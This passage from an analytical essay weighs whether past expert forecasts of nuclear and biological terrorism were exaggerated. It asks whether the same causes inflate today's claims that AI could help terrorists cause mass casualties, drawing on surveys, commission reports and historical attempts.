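Allison has a better defence than the coin: his forecast may have helped prevent the attack it predicted. In *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics* (2009), he cites President Kennedy's fear that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Mueller treats this as typical alarmism, but Allison replies that Kennedy's fear set off the diplomacy that led to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By 2009, 184 countries had renounced nuclear weapons, including 40 with the technical ability to build them, and Allison counted only "eight and one half" nuclear states, with North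 Korea as the half.

Anyone whose prediction fails could make the same excuse. If the disaster comes, the forecaster was right, and if it doesn't, the warning worked. What makes the excuse fairly good in Kennedy's case is that prevention left traces. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, both started work towards a bomb and stopped under American pressure. We can point to countries that were on the way and turned back. (Many of the other 40 may never have wanted a bomb, so the treaty doesn't deserve credit for all of them.)

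Counting the years without a nuclear terrorist attack can't show whether prevention worked. If governments cut the risk from 6.9 percent a year to 1.4 percent, the chance of a decade without an attack would be 87 percent. It would be the same if the risk had been 1.4 percent all along and governments had achieved nothing.

### What governments did, and when

Governments did a great deal to prevent an attack. According to Allison, the number of states with material usable in nuclear weapons fell from 52 in 1991 to 38 in 2009 and 24 by 2016, after President Obama had held four summits on nuclear security. More than fifty civilian research reactors that ran on highly enriched uranium shut down or switched to a fuel that is useless for bombs. The United States put 1,300 radiation detectors in its ports and doubled its intelligence budget. It also killed or captured most of the people who had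 run al-Qaeda in 2001.

Allison's best example of prevention is Ukraine, which in 2010 still had enough uranium for 15 bombs. It had given up all of this by 2012, two years before Russia seized Crimea and war broke out in the east. Allison imagines armed groups getting hold of the uranium, had it still been there, and perhaps selling it. Two of the places he names as having held it are Sevastopol, which fell to Russia, and Kharkiv, which stayed in Ukrainian hands. Russia has plenty of its own, so he probably overstates how close armed groups would have come to getting any, though few people would want to repeat the events of 2014 with the uranium still in Ukraine.

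The dates make prevention a weaker excuse for Allison's forecast, however. In 2004 he was forecasting what would happen if governments did no more than they were already doing. By then the United States had driven al-Qaeda out of its Afghan camps and had spent more than a decade paying to secure Soviet weapons. Those efforts may well have prevented an attack, but Allison knew about them when he said that an attack was more likely than not. Only later steps can excuse the forecast, and the summits didn't begin until 2010, more than halfway through his decade. If prevention explains why there was no attack before then, other measures must have been responsible, such as the continued pursuit of al-Qaeda and the security upgrades at Russian nuclear sites that Bush and Putin agreed on in 2005.

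Allison also listed developments that had made the danger worse. North Korea had tested six bombs, Pakistan was building small nuclear weapons for the battlefield, and Russia had stopped working with the United States on nuclear security after 2014. Jihadist groups had spread to more countries, and American air strikes and raids had given more people a motive for revenge. After weighing both lists, he judged that the world was doing more to prevent an attack but the danger was growing faster. He put the chance of an attack in the next decade at slightly better than even, as he had before.

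That judgment undermines the prevention defence. If the risk was about the same in 2018 as in 2004, prevention had not reduced it on balance, and the lack of an attack was luck. In the title of his 2018 article, he asks whether we beat the odds or changed them, and his own numbers imply that we beat them. His forecast for the second decade already accounted for all prevention to date, and that decade also passed without an attack. To defend both forecasts, he must appeal either to luck that had a 24 percent chance or to a large improvement in security after 2017 that he didn't foresee.

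### How far al-Qaeda got

The clearest way to tell whether prevention worked or the forecasts were wrong is to look at how far the people who wanted a bomb had got when someone stopped them.

In *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, Harmouch (2025) makes a strong case that prevention worked. She says that al-Qaeda had the ambition and even the technical ability for a WMD attack on the United States, but never succeeded because America and its allies worked relentlessly to stop it. In the 1990s the group paid $1.5 million in Sudan for uranium, which was tested in Cyprus and judged genuine. It later formed ties with a Pakistani charity run by retired nuclear scientists and military officers. She argues that al-Qaeda might have bought or built a working nuclear device if the United States had not destroyed its sanctuary in Afghanistan and won Pakistan's help.

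The Pakistani connection was alarming. According to Allison, the charity's board included a scientist who knew about weapons construction, three generals and the owner of the country's largest foundry, and two of the charity's founders met bin Laden to discuss nuclear weapons. The Sudanese purchase is less significant than it sounds, because even genuine uranium is useless for a bomb unless it is highly enriched, and there is no sign that al-Qaeda ever made anything from what it bought.

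In 2005 a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb compared what American intelligence agencies had believed about al-Qaeda's work on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons before the invasion of Afghanistan with what American forces found there. Its chapter *Case Study* concludes that the agencies had been right that al-Qaeda had limited ability to cause mass casualties with such weapons. But the war also revealed important new information about the group's research. Allison quotes the commission as saying that al-Qaeda was capable of making at least a crude nuclear device "if it could obtain fissile material", which is the main difficulty in making one.

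Former intelligence officers give prevention much of the credit. Harmouch quotes Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, who attributes the absence of al-Qaeda attacks on America after 2001 chiefly to the government, and particularly to the CIA and the National Security Agency. Morell adds that it is "even possible" that American intelligence kept al-Qaeda from acquiring a Pakistani nuclear weapon. He had access to secret information, but he is also praising his own agency, and "even possible" is a weak claim for what would have been a major success.

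Harmouch quotes Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who led the CIA's search for al-Qaeda's weapons, as saying that the group's programme was methodical and professional. Yet in *Proliferation and Terrorism* he also writes that "the odds are stacked against" a terrorist who tries to acquire a nuclear bomb. He thinks governments should deny terrorists even a remote chance of getting one, because the consequences would be so terrible. That is a good reason to guard uranium, but it does not support a probability estimate of 50 percent.

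In Harmouch's history of al-Qaeda's efforts, all the attempts to get a nuclear bomb came before 2002. The later plots she lists involve poisons, toxic chemicals, germs or a dirty bomb. Some got quite far. By her account, a network in Jordan came close in 2004 to carrying out a chemical attack with 20 tons of industrial toxins. So the security services sometimes caught plotters late, and the public heard about it. If the services had been stopping nuclear plots at a similar stage, we would expect to have heard of at least one.

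Harmouch also believes that vigilance has declined. American troops left Afghanistan in 2021, al-Qaeda has opened new training camps there, and in 2023 the director of national intelligence admitted that her agencies could no longer collect as much information as before. If Harmouch is right, this is something of a natural experiment, because the pressure she credits with preventing an attack has eased while the intent remains. There has been no nuclear attack in the five years since the withdrawal. That is only weak evidence against her, since even at Allison's 6.9 percent annual risk, there is a 70 percent chance of five years without an attack. Another twenty years without one would be much stronger evidence.

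### Guns, trucks and missing talent

Allison's explanation for the absence of nuclear terrorism has little to do with prevention. He sees it as part of the larger puzzle of why the United States had suffered no attack of any kind on the scale of 11 September since 2001. Just after that day, he says, anyone willing to bet that terrorists would not kill more than 100 people in a single attack there in the next 16 years could have got odds of a thousand to one.

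Allison concludes that terrorists mostly lacked organisational ability rather than means. Assault rifles and trucks are easy to get, and no government can guard every shopping mall and church. But the man who planned the 11 September attacks was exceptional, and the advances in al-Qaeda's bomb-making seem to have come from a single person. Allison also doubts whether analysts, himself included, have a good grasp of the fundamentals.

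This points towards error. If terrorists rarely managed large attacks with rifles, which require no uranium or knowledge of physics, the experts probably overestimated how many capable people were trying to kill on a large scale. Prevention surely explains part of the shortage of such people, because the United States kept killing al-Qaeda's planners. But those killings don't explain why so few capable people in the rest of the world took up the cause.

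### Seizures of stolen uranium

Thefts of fissile material give a more direct measure of how close anyone came. Allison reports that 99 countries recorded 1,266 trafficking incidents over twelve years in an International Atomic Energy Agency database, and that 18 of them involved highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Mueller counted ten known thefts of highly enriched uranium in a decade, totaling less than 16 pounds, or about 7 kilograms. The agency treats 25 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. In 2006 Georgian authorities arrested Oleg Khinsagov, a Russian carrying 100 grams of highly enriched uranium. He claimed to have many kilograms more, but as a seller he had good reason to exaggerate.

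The disturbing fact about the 18 cases is that nobody had reported any of the material missing before the police found it. If owners don't notice thefts, the number of known thefts may be far below the true number. The director of the CIA told the Senate in 2005 that Russian facilities could not account for enough material to make a weapon. (Missing from the accounts is not the same as stolen, particularly where the accounts were poor to begin with.)

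To show how easily smugglers cross borders, Allison reports that the authorities seized about 36 of the 275 tons of cocaine that moved through Mexico towards the United States each year, or 13 percent. If the authorities also caught 13 percent of stolen uranium, the 7 kilograms seized would imply that about 55 kilograms were stolen, enough for two bombs.

That is probably too high. Cocaine smugglers sell to regular customers along routes they have used for years, whereas someone with stolen uranium has to find a buyer among strangers, any of whom may be a policeman. Even if the 55 kilograms did exist, it was divided among many thieves, and no terrorist group is known to have since gathered enough of it for a bomb. Either the thieves and the terrorists couldn't find each other, or few terrorists were trying to buy. That would be a reason to guard uranium better, but it would also suggest that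 the steps after theft were harder than the high forecasts assumed.

Whole weapons are a simpler case because they are easier to count. In December 1991 Dick Cheney, then secretary of defence, said that if the Soviets kept control of 99 percent of their weapons, as many as 250 could still escape. Twenty-five years later, according to Allison, nobody had found any loose. Prevention deserves much of the credit, since the United States paid for a large programme to help collect and destroy the Soviet weapons. Cheney's figure was also a guess about what could happen.

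### The missing near-successes

Attacks that almost succeed should be more common than attacks that succeed, so we can learn more from their absence. With the inputs Bunn chose for his model, only 28 percent (0.4 × 0.7) of the groups that got a weapon or the material for one would go on to explode it, so we should expect between three and four such acquisitions for every nuclear explosion.

Bunn's numbers imply that groups would get nuclear material 2.4 times in twenty years (0.6 attempts a year × 0.2 × 20). The chance of no explosion in that time is about 50 percent, but the chance that no group gets the material is only 9 percent. Allison gave no such breakdown. If we apply Bunn's to a 51 percent chance of an explosion in each decade, we would expect groups to get the material about five times in two decades, and the chance that none would is less than 1 percent.

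No failed attempt with bomb material is publicly known, though governments may have kept some secret. If half of the failures never came to light, the chance of seeing neither an explosion nor a failed attempt rises to about 22 percent on Bunn's numbers and 4 percent on Allison's. Two decades without an explosion alone favour the rival estimate of 1 percent a decade over Allison's by a factor of four. Including the absence of known failed attempts raises that factor to about 25.

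The lack of near-successes makes luck an unlikely explanation. If nuclear terrorism had been more likely than not, there would probably have been some near-successes even without an attack. Their absence also counts against the idea that the security services kept stopping plots at the last moment.

The absence of captured or half-built bombs is not evidence against prevention at the source. If guards and locks stop terrorists from getting uranium, there will be no such bombs to find. If the uranium has left the country, there may not even be a failed burglary, and a group that knows how hard the material is to get may never try. The record would therefore look much the same whether early prevention worked perfectly or there was never a threat.

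The number of attempts is some evidence, though. Bunn's inputs imply that terrorists would make 12 attempts in twenty years to get a bomb or fissile material, and the public record contains far fewer. The Islamic State had territory, money and recruits, yet the most suggestive evidence Allison cites of its nuclear ambitions is surveillance footage of a Belgian research facility. Better security may have discouraged some groups, but it is hard to believe that it discouraged nearly all of them without any being caught trying. Premise 2, that faults of judgment produced the high forecasts, is therefore most plausible as a claim about demand, because the forecasters expected more groups to make a serious effort than ever did. It is much less secure as a claim about supply, because nobody knows whether those few groups could have obtained the uranium if governments had not removed it.

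## Why the nuclear forecasts ran high, and whether the same causes act on AI claims

Premise 3 of the discount argument holds that whatever led forecasters after 2001 to expect far more groups to try for a bomb than ever did now leads people to exaggerate what terrorists will do with AI. Critics have proposed several causes for the high nuclear forecasts, and Allison himself admitted to one of them.

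### Who becomes an expert

Two weeks after Lugar published his survey, Carl Bialik of The Wall Street Journal argued that arms experts have "a natural bias toward overstating risk" because a greater risk makes their expertise more valuable and brings them prominence and even funding. Bialik, whom Booker and colleagues quote, added that politicians who commission such forecasts probably want to raise awareness, and that alarming results do this best.

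Michael Krepon, who had answered the survey, preferred an explanation other than self-interest. In Arms Control Wonk he quoted the scholar Richard Betts, who said that the people interested in the question are "those inclined to be worried about it". Of the 84 experts who answered Lugar's question about spending, 79 percent said their own country spent too little on stopping the spread of these weapons, and none said it spent too much. We would expect these answers if the experts were self-interested or inclined to worry, but also if governments really were spending too little.

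In *A Response to the Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*, Allison wrote that experts, officials and presidential candidates were "virtually unanimous" that nuclear terrorism was a real and present danger. Agreement among the experts is weaker evidence than it appears, because we should expect near-unanimity from people who entered a field because its subject worried them. But this selection alone needn't raise their average estimate much. Suppose people's estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 20 percent, and those with estimates above 10 percent are three times as likely to enter the field. The specialists' average is then 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 15, or 12.5 percent, compared with 10 percent for everyone. Even within this self-selected field, Jeffrey Lewis's estimate was a tenth of Garwin's.

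Selection almost certainly affects AI claims too, since people who think engineered epidemics are unlikely rarely spend their careers on them. The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn went further in *Propaganda or Science*, accusing the grant-maker Open Philanthropy of paying for weak science that others could cite in favour of banning open-source AI models, which anyone can download and modify. Smith replied that Open Philanthropy had also funded research arguing that AI contributes little to biological risk. An employee of one organisation it funds could recall it requesting only one project in a year and a half. These replies are evidence against Open Philanthropy steering its researchers, but a funder who worries about epidemics can still choose applicants who share the worry.

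Secrecy makes bias harder to correct. An employee of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that Open Philanthropy funds, said that researchers often have evidence they consider too dangerous to publish, but admitted that a researcher who misreads secret evidence is still wrong. 1a3orn answered that an organisation that wants new laws based on secret evidence must be above reproach, and should pay trusted opponents to work with it. That seems right, and it would help more than discounting claims by a fixed amount to allow for bias.

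### What the companies gain and lose

AI companies, unlike the nuclear forecasters, sell something a terrorist could use, which gives them motives both to overstate the danger and to understate it. A model that could help start an epidemic sounds powerful, which may impress investors. A ban on open-source models would also remove some of the cheapest competition to companies that sell access to closed ones. But a company that finds its own model dangerous may have to delay or restrict it.

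OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 would help people build biological weapons and found only a marginal advantage over ordinary internet searches, according to Hiebert, in *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?* OpenAI would be unlikely to publish that result if it were trying to frighten the public. But the result also helps it justify selling GPT-4, so reassuring findings from AI laboratories deserve some suspicion too.

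Restrictions are better evidence of sincerity than warnings because a company can lose customers by imposing them. Peter Bergen notes in the CTC Sentinel (2026) that OpenAI announced new protections in July 2025 against questions aimed at "bioweaponization". A filter like this will sometimes refuse a biologist with a legitimate question, who may then switch to a competitor. Lugar's experts risked no comparable loss by giving a high estimate.

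Still, a company might restrict its models even if it thought an attack very unlikely. Suppose a filter costs 10 million dollars a year in lost business, and an attack it would have prevented would cost the company 100 billion. The filter is worth having if the chance of such an attack is more than 1 in 10,000 a year. The restrictions are therefore evidence that companies take the danger seriously, but not that anyone there thinks an attack is probable.

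### When advocates give estimates

Allison admits he may have slipped into advocacy, and his article shows how that could have happened. The referees who asked him for a probability had policymakers in mind, and one wag told him that most people in Washington are moved by consequences that could happen on their watch. He also argues that precautions against nuclear terrorism are cheap enough to be worth taking even if the odds are much lower than he thinks. He may be right, but that argument gives an advocate little reason to be careful about the probability, since his advice would be the same at lower odds and a higher figure is more persuasive.

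Lugar was also an advocate. His aide Dan Diller told Booker and colleagues that the report concentrated on the risk percentages in its first part because the team knew they would attract the most news coverage. When Lugar asked what the world's top priority should be, 27 of the 85 experts named his own programme for securing Soviet weapons. Booker and colleagues warn that people may answer a survey in a way that pleases the person running it. (The programme's record was also a perfectly good reason to name it.)

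Work on AI also mixes advocacy with research. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, call for better tests of AI models, but add that it may already be too late for such tests to be of meaningful use. 1a3orn complains about researchers who report an experiment that might show a risk and then propose new laws in the same paper.

But the AI warnings usually go wrong in a different way. Allison gave a probability that was probably too high, whereas the signatories of the June 2026 letter gave none and conceded that the evidence about present threats was mixed. The policy paper that 1a3orn criticised has a footnote saying that its authors do not claim existing models are too risky. 1a3orn admitted paying too little attention to this distinction, but replied that the paper describes dangers from models that may be far off and then recommends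 starting on measures soon. If the fault is vagueness about when a model will become dangerous, the remedy is to ask which models the warning covers, because dividing a probability by some factor won't correct that vagueness.

### Fifty percent as "I don't know"

Answers to Lugar's ten-year nuclear question cluster in the fifties, which suggests that some experts wrote "50" to mean "I don't know". The same cluster appears in most of his other questions about attacks. Across all eight attack questions, 12.3 percent of answers fell in the fifties, compared with 4.5 percent in the forties and 3.7 percent in the sixties.

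For every kind of weapon, more experts gave an answer between 50 and 59 percent when Lugar asked about ten years than when he asked about five. We would expect this if people tend to answer 50 percent as questions get harder, but an expert who said 25 percent for five years might also have just doubled it for ten.

Thirteen experts gave answers in the fifties on the ten-year nuclear question. If we assume those answers were all exactly 50 percent and leave them out, the mean falls from 29 percent to about 25, and the median falls from 20 percent to somewhere in the teens. Leaving out the four experts who said 100 percent as well lowers the mean to about 20. The habit of answering 50 may therefore account for a modest part of the high average, but most of the experts who gave substantial odds chose other numbers. Allison's 51 percent also looks more like the smallest whole number that fits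 the phrase "more likely than not" than like a measurement.

This cause can't have much effect on AI claims that contain no percentages, but it could easily return if someone sent today's biosecurity experts a form like Lugar's. Booker and colleagues recommend asking for a range as well as a single figure. That would help, because an expert who writes "5 to 95 percent" makes it clear that she doesn't know.

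### Wanting a weapon and being able to make one

In November 2001 bin Laden told a Pakistani journalist that al-Qaeda had chemical and nuclear weapons "as deterrent". In 2003 a militant Saudi cleric gave religious approval for using such weapons on large numbers of American civilians. These statements were good evidence that al-Qaeda and its sympathisers wanted WMD, but very poor evidence that they could make any.

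The anthrax letters of 2001 encouraged people to confuse motive with ability. They arrived weeks after the attacks of 11 September and contained the words "Death to America" and "Allah is great", so they seemed to show that terrorists already had biological weapons. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a biological weapons researcher for the American government. Al-Qaeda had the motive that people feared, but the letters did not show that it had the ability.

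People who warn about AI more often make the reverse mistake. They show that a model can answer difficult questions about viruses, but give no evidence that anyone will use the answers in an attack. Bergen does offer some evidence about terrorists. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram and found that they had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, after members of the Islamic State trained them in person. None of this involved WMD. The interviews show that terrorists will adopt AI, but not that many of them want to cause an epidemic.

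Few groups made a serious effort to get a nuclear bomb, and the groups that might want to start an epidemic come largely from the same small population. A forecaster who assumes there are many of them is probably repeating a mistake made in the nuclear forecasts. But if AI makes a biological weapon feasible for one person, the relevant population also includes individuals who would never have considered building a nuclear bomb, and the nuclear record provides much less evidence about them.

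### The shortage of organisers

Allison calls organisational ability the terrorists' "Achilles' heel". But many terrorists were well educated. In 2006 Bergen and Swati Pandey examined 79 terrorists responsible for five major attacks on Western targets and found that more than half had attended university. More than half of those had scientific or technical degrees. Forecasters who counted hostile, educated people would therefore have overestimated how many could run a long and difficult project.

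Many warnings about AI concern a single person, so they leave out organisation. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, complain that AI companies concentrate on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglect states and organised groups. Someone who works alone has no colleagues to manage, but nobody will notice his mistakes or do what he can't.

Whether warnings about AI repeat the nuclear experts' mistake depends on which skills AI can replace. If a model only answers questions, its user still has to plan the work and keep it going, which terrorists have rarely managed. If it can also plan, check results and suggest what to do when something fails, it supplies some of what they lacked. Allison warned that the picture "could also change dramatically overnight" if terrorists stopped being technically inept. The nuclear experts overlooked a weakness that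 terrorists already had. People who warn about AI can recognize that weakness and still predict, rightly or wrongly, that it will matter less.

### How the caveats disappeared

Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited the Lugar survey between 2005 and mid-2023, and classed 105 of them, or 88 percent, as uncritical. That label is a little unfair to 15 of the 105, which raised doubts about the survey before using its numbers. Without those 15, the share falls to 76 percent, which is still high. Some of the rest only listed the survey in a footnote or as further reading. Of the 94 documents that quoted specific values, only 14 mentioned how widely the answers varied.

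These citations came after the survey, so they can't explain why the experts gave high answers. There is also little sign that they persuaded anyone. Booker and colleagues found no official policy document from Congress or the executive branch that relied on the survey, and suspect that people mainly used it to support what they already believed. But people who repeated the forecast dropped its qualifications, so the public saw a more alarming version than the experts had given.

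The same thing has clearly happened with AI. In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn checked every citation on biological risk in the policy paper and called the result "an illusion of evidence". The best support came from statements by Anthropic, based on data that outsiders could not see. According to 1a3orn, the rest led back to one experiment, which could not measure uplift because it had no control group. One of the policy paper's co-authors accepted that the criticism of its sources was valid.

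News reports can greatly exaggerate what AI has done. A scientist at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in North Carolina, set a drug-discovery model to look for toxic compounds instead of safe ones, and it produced a long list of candidates. In its account of this work, The Blaze said that in 2022 an AI "invented 40,000 new chemical weapons" in six hours. As the terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin pointed out, the list didn't show that anyone could make the compounds or that they would be stable and effective. Drug companies use the same method and find very few usable compounds among millions.

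Unlike the nuclear forecasters, AI researchers can respond to such criticism with an experiment. *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* reported that the research organisations RAND and Gryphon Scientific were writing up a comparison between teams that planned an attack with only the internet and teams that also had a language model. Premise 3 is therefore well supported for AI claims as most people encounter them, but less so for the research behind them. Someone who reads the original study can see what it found and doesn't have to guess how much the findings were exaggerated.

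### Mauroni's challenge and the best reply

Mauroni supposes, for the sake of argument, that an AI model has no safeguards and will give anyone the published research on dangerous pathogens. Even then, he argues, a disturbed loner with a high-school education would have to follow the procedures correctly, handle the material safely, carry it to a public place and release it, all without telling anyone. Mauroni asks why such a man wouldn't instead buy a rifle and shoot up a mall.

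Bergen's figures support him on this point. Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, killed 49 people with guns at an Orlando nightclub in 2016. That was about ten times as many as Ivins killed with anthrax after a career in biological weapons research.

Mauroni also challenges people who give these warnings to name a terrorist group with such plans, and asks whether they are still fantasising about "apocalyptic death cults". He would rather spend the money on natural pandemics, which he considers much more probable. He would also rather have intelligence agencies watch dangerous people than have regulators supervise data centres.

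The death cult, at least, has a real precedent in Aum Shinrikyo, which had apocalyptic beliefs, tens of thousands of followers and hundreds of millions of dollars. It killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Mauroni also chose about the least capable attacker he could have, a loner with a high-school education.

More importantly, he describes the typical terrorist, but the risk of an epidemic depends on exceptional ones. Suppose that only 1 violent extremist in 1,000 would prefer a disease to a rifle, and that AI raises that person's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The risk of an epidemic becomes a hundred times greater, even though the other 999 still choose rifles.

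This reply shows that Mauroni's argument doesn't rule out a large increase in risk, but not that AI has caused one. Brent, McKelvey and Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, write that the remaining barriers "are falling apart", but Mauroni disputes that. Settling the dispute requires evidence about how hard it is to obtain and spread a pathogen, not about the motives of those who give or dismiss the warnings.

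### The opposite error

Some officials dismissed the CIA's warnings about al-Qaeda in 2001 because they were preoccupied with hostile states such as Iraq. Bergen connects this failure with the strategist Thomas Schelling's remark, in a 1962 foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor, that planners tend "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". A possibility that nobody has thought seriously about looks strange, so people assume it is improbable and decide that they needn't think seriously about it.

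Bergen treats this as a reason to take AI-enabled weapons seriously, but the same foreword supports the sceptics. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) quotes the foreword at greater length, including Schelling's warning about an obsession with a few dangers "that may be familiar rather than likely". Nuclear terrorism was very familiar by the time of Lugar's survey, as both candidates in the 2004 presidential election had called it the most serious threat to American security. Open letters and headlines have also made AI-assisted epidemics familiar, so Schelling's first warning may now apply better to the chemical weapons and improvised explosives that Hersman and Nelson think AI companies neglect.

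Underestimating one threat can lead people to exaggerate the next. Mueller (2005) notes that Albert Wohlstetter, Roberta's husband, argued that the balance of power with the Soviet Union was "delicate", on the assumption that the Soviets might prove as clever, lucky and desperate as Japan had been in 1941. After 11 September, the officials who had discounted al-Qaeda exaggerated the threat, and Vice President Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit. Lugar's experts answered his questions little more than three years after the attacks, when it was natural to want to avoid another failure of imagination.

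A sceptic who dismisses warnings about AI because the nuclear forecasts failed may be overcorrecting. Experts have often underestimated how quickly AI models would improve, so readers who discount predictions of what terrorists will do as exaggerated should not automatically discount claims about what the models can do.

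## Forecasts of biological and chemical attacks as a closer comparison

Most claims that AI will enable mass killing concern disease, so earlier forecasts of biological and chemical attacks are a closer comparison than forecasts of nuclear terrorism. They also help test an objection to the discount argument, which is that nuclear experts went wrong only because they underrated how hard it is to get fissile material. Biological weapons don't require fissile material, so if experts overestimated biological attacks too, they must have made some other mistake as well.

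### What Lugar's experts expected

Lugar asked his experts for the probability of "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities", and asked about chemical weapons in almost the same words. He defined neither "major" nor "numerous". The mean estimate of the probability over ten years was 32.6 percent for a biological attack and 30.5 percent for a chemical one. The experts disagreed widely. Of the 79 who answered the biological question, 32 put the risk at 40 percent or more, including four at 97 percent or above, while three put it below 4 percent.

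Lugar reported ten-year medians of 20 percent for a biological attack and 15 percent for a chemical one, but the chemical figure looks like a mistake. Booker and colleagues counted from his chart that only 35 of 80 experts answered below 20 percent, so the median must have been at least 20 percent. Someone may have accidentally copied the five-year median, which Lugar also reported as 15 percent.

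The experts thought a biological attack about as likely as a nuclear one, which they put at 29.2 percent on average, and Booker and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two. This is odd, because a nuclear explosion in a city might kill a hundred thousand people, while a biological attack with "numerous fatalities" might kill thirty. Experts who thought mainly about the obstacles should have rated the biological attack much more likely. Booker and colleagues also estimated the individual answers from the charts, and found that the kind of weapon and the length of the period together explained only 8 percent of the variation. They don't know what explained the rest. Plausibly, many experts were reporting how worried they were in general, an error that would carry over from one weapon to another.

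Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes similar evidence from a more recent tournament. Its 170 participants were specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts. Among other things, they estimated the chance that an asteroid, a supervolcano or another natural disaster would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The third of participants who worried most about AI put this at 0.14 percent, and the third who worried least put it at 0.01 percent. AI does not cause natural disasters, so participants' general outlook was affecting their estimates. Like Richard Betts, Clancy suspects that worried people become specialists, whereas superforecasters who are too optimistic find out when their forecasts fail.

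### "More likely than not" by 2013

In December 2008 an American government commission on WMD and terrorism published a report called *World at Risk*. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* quotes its main forecast, which was that "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency", terrorists were "more likely than not" to use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. The commission also thought terrorists were more likely to get and use a biological weapon than a nuclear one. The forecast was hardly an independent judgment, because Graham Allison was a member of the commission and had used the phrase "more likely than not" in 2004.

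Two months later, D'Agostino and Martin (2009) summarised the forecast in the abstract of *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* but left out the condition about acting decisively.

Whether the forecast came true depends on what counts as using a weapon of mass destruction. The terrorism researchers Gary Ackerman, Zachary Kallenborn and Philipp Bleek report in the CTC Sentinel's *The Biological Threat* (2022) that a global database of more than 200,000 terrorist events between 1970 and 2019 lists 38 involving biological weapons. That is 0.02 percent of the total, or about 0.76 a year. If such events happened at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in five years would be 1 − *e*^(−3.8), or 98 percent. At least one event before the deadline might count. In April 2013 someone posted letters containing ricin, a plant poison, to President Obama and a senator, though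 nobody was hurt.

If those letters count, the commission was right, but then it had also given far too low a probability to something that happens every year or two. The commissioners presumably had in mind an attack that would kill many people. No terrorist carried out such an attack with a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon by the end of 2013. (Nerve gas killed hundreds of people near Damascus that August, but the attackers were almost certainly Syrian government forces.)

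Prevention is a weak explanation for this forecast's failure. In January 2010 the commission was still calling for an urgent expansion of work on vaccines and other defences, which suggests it did not think the world had yet acted decisively. By then its warning had also become more dramatic. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Biological Threats* (2010) says the commission claimed that a bioterrorist attack that would "fundamentally change the character of life for the world's democracies" was highly likely within four years. No such attack occurred.

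The Center's experts had disagreed at the time. They objected that the exercises used to predict catastrophe made unrealistic assumptions about how diseases behave and ignored how hard it would be for terrorists to organise an attack. Their dissent makes it harder to say that "the experts" were wrong. People remember an official commission's alarming forecast better than a reply in a specialist magazine, so a collection of famous forecasts will contain too many alarming ones. A discount based on such a collection will be too large for the average expert's forecasts, although it may be about right for those that reach the newspapers.

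### Two later surveys

For *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) asked 59 experts how likely a large-scale biological attack affecting at least 100 people was within ten years. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and may then change their own. The answers still ranged from 1 to 100 percent, with a mean of 57.5 percent. Experts with a background in biology gave lower estimates than the others. They may have known better how often biological work fails, though they may also have been reluctant to think of their own field as dangerous.

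The ten years ended in 2025, and nobody has publicly reported an attack of that size. The absence of such an attack is a little less certain than the absence of a nuclear explosion, because a biological attack can be mistaken for an accident. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon deliberately gave about 750 people food poisoning, and health officials at first blamed careless restaurant workers. Nobody died, so the attack would not have counted under Lugar's question, but it would easily have counted under Boddie's.

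A forecaster in 2015 might also have based a rough estimate on that attack. If it was the only terrorist attack with germs to affect 100 people in the previous 45 years, the base rate was about 2.2 percent a year, or 20 percent over ten years. The experts' mean was almost three times the ten-year figure. However, a rate based on one event is very uncertain. The experts were also considering attacks by states, and they may have had good reason to think the danger was growing.

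The lack of an attack doesn't refute either survey. If Lugar's mean was right for the decade from 2005 and Boddie's for the decade from 2015, the chance of no attack in either decade was 0.674 × 0.425, or 29 percent. That outcome is about 3.4 times as likely under the rival estimate of 1 percent a decade, compared with about four times in Allison's case.

An exercise that Clancy describes is more useful because it produced a number of attacks and not just a yes or no. In a report published in 2014, Ackerman had futurists and biosecurity experts estimate the chance that each of various groups would carry out a biological attack between 2013 and 2022. Clancy added up the probabilities to get the number of attacks the experts expected, and compared it with the number that occurred, which was "apparently 1". If attacks happen independently, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of seeing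 no more than one:

| Experts' estimates | Attacks expected | Chance of one or none |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.23 | 65% |
| Middle | 2.75 | 24% |
| High | 5.4 | 3% |

The middle estimates were 2.75 times too high, but even if they had been perfectly accurate, a result this low would occur about a quarter of the time. It would be even less surprising if attacks tend to come in clusters, because many decades would then have few or none. Clancy considers the result only slight evidence that the lower estimates were better.

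The definition of an attack matters here too. The terrorism database's long-run average is between seven and eight biological events per decade. Clancy's count of one attack from 2013 to 2022 means either that the decade was unusually quiet or that the count used a stricter definition than the database. By the database's definition, the experts' middle estimate of 2.75 might have been too low.

### The people who tried

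Forecasts of mass-casualty attacks have to be compared with a small number of real attempts. Bergen's article in the CTC Sentinel covers the main attempts of the past three decades.

| Attackers | What they had | What they used | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1995 | Tens of thousands of followers, hundreds of millions of dollars, trained scientists | Nerve gas on the Tokyo subway | 13 |
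| Bruce Ivins, according to the FBI, 2001 | A career in biological weapons research and access to secure government laboratories | Anthrax letters | 5 |
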